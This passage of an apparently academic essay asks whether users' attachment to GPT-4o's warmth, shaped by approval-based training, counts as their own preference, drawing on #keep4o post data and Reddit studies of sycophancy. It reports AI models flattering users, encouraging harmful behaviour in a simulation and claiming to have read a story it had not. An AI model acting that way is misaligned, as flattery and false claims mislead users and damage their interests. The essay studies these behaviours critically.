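Listeners keep playing the songs they like, publishers print more copies of novels that sell, and breeders produce puppies with appealing faces. The selection account seems too broad, because if selection for appeal were enough to make people's fondness suspect, their fondness for every popular song would be suspect too, which is absurd.

The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks selection alone discredits a preference. To answer it, a proponent of the selection account has to name a feature of chatbots that songs and novels lack. The main candidates are that chatbots tailor their replies to the individual, that they give advice, and that users can approve of replies that don't serve their interests.

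#### Replies fitted to the individual

Unlike a song, which is the same for every listener, a chatbot's reply depends on what the user has written. Lin argues that people's companions became irreplaceable because each user's GPT-4o had learned that person's style and needs over months. Two users could end up with very different companions, though the differences came from saved notes and the conversations themselves rather than from the model's weights.

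Fitting a product to a customer isn't sinister in itself, since tailors and hairdressers do it too. It becomes a problem when it lets a system treat susceptible people differently, as in the simulation where a model encouraged harmful behavior in only 2% of its users. Personalization also makes it harder for users to compare experiences. Someone who suspects that a novel is bad can ask a friend who has read it, but her friends haven't read her conversations with a chatbot. Users partly overcome this by posting screenshots.

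#### Advice from the thing one is attached to

Unlike a novel, a chatbot can tell a user whether to call her sister, and can answer when she asks if she spends too much time using it. So she may learn new wants from the product itself, which would make the chatbot both the product being sold and a social influence like the neighbors whose example Hayek thought so powerful.

Some human advisers have a similar double role, such as a broker who earns commission on what he recommends. We still treat his clients' choices as their own, but we expect him to disclose the commission and give suitable advice, and we don't treat their satisfaction as sufficient proof that he did. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compare chatbots with mentors and therapists, who earn trust by being willing to say unwelcome things. They also cite research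 by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily took an assistant's personal advice but their well-being did not improve.

#### Approval that diverges from the user's interest

A pop song is mostly meant to be enjoyed, so listeners' approval is a good measure of its success. Approval is a much worse measure of advice about a marriage, where the consequences may take months to appear. Anderson and colleagues make this distinction when they say that training on preferences works well if people can judge success immediately, for example by checking that a program runs. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on advice about quarrels, people rated sycophantic replies more highly even though those replies made them less willing to make up.

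People also buy cigarettes and junk food against their own interests, so the gap between approval and interests isn't peculiar to AI. Dog breeding is a better comparison than the objection suggests. Buyers liked flat faces, breeders supplied them, and many of the resulting dogs struggle to breathe. We can think the selection went wrong without doubting that the owners love their dogs. With a chatbot, the selection may harm the user herself.

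None of these differences is unique to chatbots, but few other products combine all three, and whether a chatbot does depends partly on how it is used. A user who loved GPT-4o for its limericks or role-play has a preference much like a taste for novels, so the objection holds for her. It is much weaker for someone who relied on the same model to judge whether he was right to leave his wife.

### What the #keep4o posts asked for

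*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), the small study that The Decoder described, provides the figures needed to judge how much of the protest trained warmth could explain. It covers 1,482 English-language posts on X with the #keep4o hashtag, written by 381 accounts between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two coders read every post and labeled it with any of ten codes that applied.

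About 27% of the posts expressed "relational attachment", such as treating GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% expressed "instrumental dependency". The groups overlap:

| What the post expressed | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relational attachment only | 309 | 20.9% |
| Both | 93 | 6.3% |
| Instrumental dependency only | 99 | 6.7% |
| Neither | 981 | 66.2% |

Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, received the code for productivity, although Lai describes the 13% mainly as people who needed GPT-4o for work. Most of the other posts in the category must have received the "personal relevance" code, which is closer to warmth than to work because it covers feeling valued, validated and understood.

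The counts are also less certain. According to the paper, a code counted only if both coders assigned it, but the published counts match the first coder's labels alone. The reported disagreements imply that both coders saw companionship in about 215 posts, but personal relevance in only about 40 and productivity in only about 32. The finding that many posts expressed attachment is still fairly secure, but the 13% figure is not reliable.

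Trained warmth could plausibly explain much of the 27%, though some of that attachment may have come from habit. Counting every post with any of the ten codes, even productivity, raises the share to only 41%. The coders found neither attachment nor dependence in the other 59%.

Warmth may still have influenced those posts. Someone who writes only "we paid for model choice" may care about the choice because she loves one of the models. We can't infer from the shares what fraction of protesters were attached to a model, because the shares describe the arguments people made in public, and the ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of the posts.

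Loss of choice was a more common theme than attachment. Lai doesn't report its share directly, but her accuracy figures for a word-matching program imply that the coders saw some loss of choice in about 45% of posts, including those that only complained that the change was sudden. They saw an explicit or forced loss in about 23%.

Other users complained about quality. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who valued GPT-4o's critiques of fiction because it noticed symbolism and irony without being asked. The user said GPT-5 pretended to have read a story that it clearly hadn't. Keeman and Keeman suggest that research on AI companions supports interpreting the protest as grief over an attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost capability. That interpretation fits some of the posts well, but not this complaint or the many posts about choice.

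#### Did losing the choice drive the protest?

Lai concludes that taking away users' choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. The word-matching program flagged language about lost choice and about rights, consent or democracy. Posts that mentioned lost choice used rights language 27.7% of the time, compared with 14.9% for other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", the rate was 51.6%. Language about grief and friendship showed no significant link of this kind.

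According to reactance theory in psychology, people who lose a freedom want it more, especially if someone openly takes it from them. This could intensify a protest regardless of how warm the product was.

But Lai acknowledges that the result is an association, and it is a fragile one. The program found only about a tenth of the posts in which the coders had seen a loss of choice. Lai says she kept the two word lists separate, yet the published examples include "removed without consent" as a sign of coercion and "consent" as a sign of rights language, so one phrase might have counted as both. It is also not very surprising that people who say a company forced something on them talk about their rights.

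The larger difficulty is that users lost GPT-4o and the ability to choose it at the same time. To separate the two, OpenAI would have had to keep offering all its other older models without GPT-4o, then see who still protested. People campaigned again when OpenAI retired the model in February 2026 with two weeks' notice, so the suddenness of the first withdrawal can't be the whole explanation. But OpenAI had again removed both the model and the choice.

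### Would users keep the preference if they knew how it arose?

One way to decide how much a preference should count is to ask whether the person would keep it after learning where it came from. A man who knows that a teacher gave him his taste for poetry usually goes on enjoying it. If he learns that a friend praised a restaurant in return for free meals, he may lose interest in going there.

This test needs care, because Alice approves of the assistant's influence as a result of that influence. A user's approval should therefore count for more if she gives it after some time away from the chatbot, or if she knew before she started using it how the developers had trained it.

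The flattering update of April 2025 is the nearest thing to a real test. Test users had liked the new version, but many people rejected it within days of its release. A compliment loses much of its value when a user finds that the model compliments everyone, which may be why people can prefer a flattering reply in a comparison but still find a flattering model annoying. The evidence is limited because the people who complained may not have been the ones who clicked thumbs-up, and most of them were reacting to the flattery itself, not to its origin in user ratings. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained again when the assistant later became cold, so people were rejecting crude flattery rather than warmth.

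Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied what people say when they notice sycophancy. They searched Reddit's ChatGPT forum for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025. Users had invented several ways to detect it. One pitched deliberately bad business ideas to see if ChatGPT would object, and it never did. Others gave the same question to a rival chatbot, or asked it twice with different slants.

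Users didn't always detect excessive agreeableness reliably. One user remembered GPT-4o's April version as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable. If the user meant April 2025, that is nearly the reverse of what OpenAI reported.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or related behavior and 9.46% were negative. They matched words against lists, which can't reliably distinguish praise for flattery from praise for friendliness, so the small difference means nothing. The quotations are more informative. A mental health practitioner defended GPT-4o's validation as healing for people with depression or trauma. Another user compared it to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's "unconditional positive regard", which means accepting a client without judgment. But a third had believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, and gave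 it up when he realized that the praise meant nothing.

These defenders knew about the flattery and valued it anyway, which supports the claim that the preference is their own. But they could know that the model flattered them without knowing why. Users blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback in only about 0.05% of the discussions. Many others believed instead that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep them engaged. The study therefore contains very little endorsement from people who knew about approval training and accepted that it had shaped their preference.

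It also contains evidence that some people want something other than what pleases them in the moment. Nearly 8% of the discussions were about instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic. One user told it to challenge his faulty reasoning, and others asked it to point out their blind spots. A company that looked only at thumbs-up clicks could miss this wish, because a person can want criticism in general and still rate a reply lower when it criticizes her.

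The #keep4o campaigners are harder to classify. They still wanted GPT-4o after OpenAI explained how user feedback can favor agreeable replies, but the movement denies that the model was sycophantic. Rejecting the explanation is different from accepting it and keeping the preference. Critics can't treat the denial as a symptom of manipulation either, because then nothing a user said could count in her favor.

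To get a clearer answer, researchers could recruit people who have used a warm chatbot for months and give a random half of them an accurate account of how ratings shaped its manner. Everyone would then use a less warm but equally capable version for two weeks before choosing how warm their chatbot should be afterward. If the informed group chose as much warmth as the others, that would be good evidence that people keep the preference after learning its origin. If they chose less, defenders of the consumer-preference account would have to explain why ordinary customers changed their minds when they learned how the product came to please them.

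Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being, which would produce similar evidence. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think problems through with them, or challenge them. A user who asks for a challenge is saying in advance that she wants some replies she won't enjoy.
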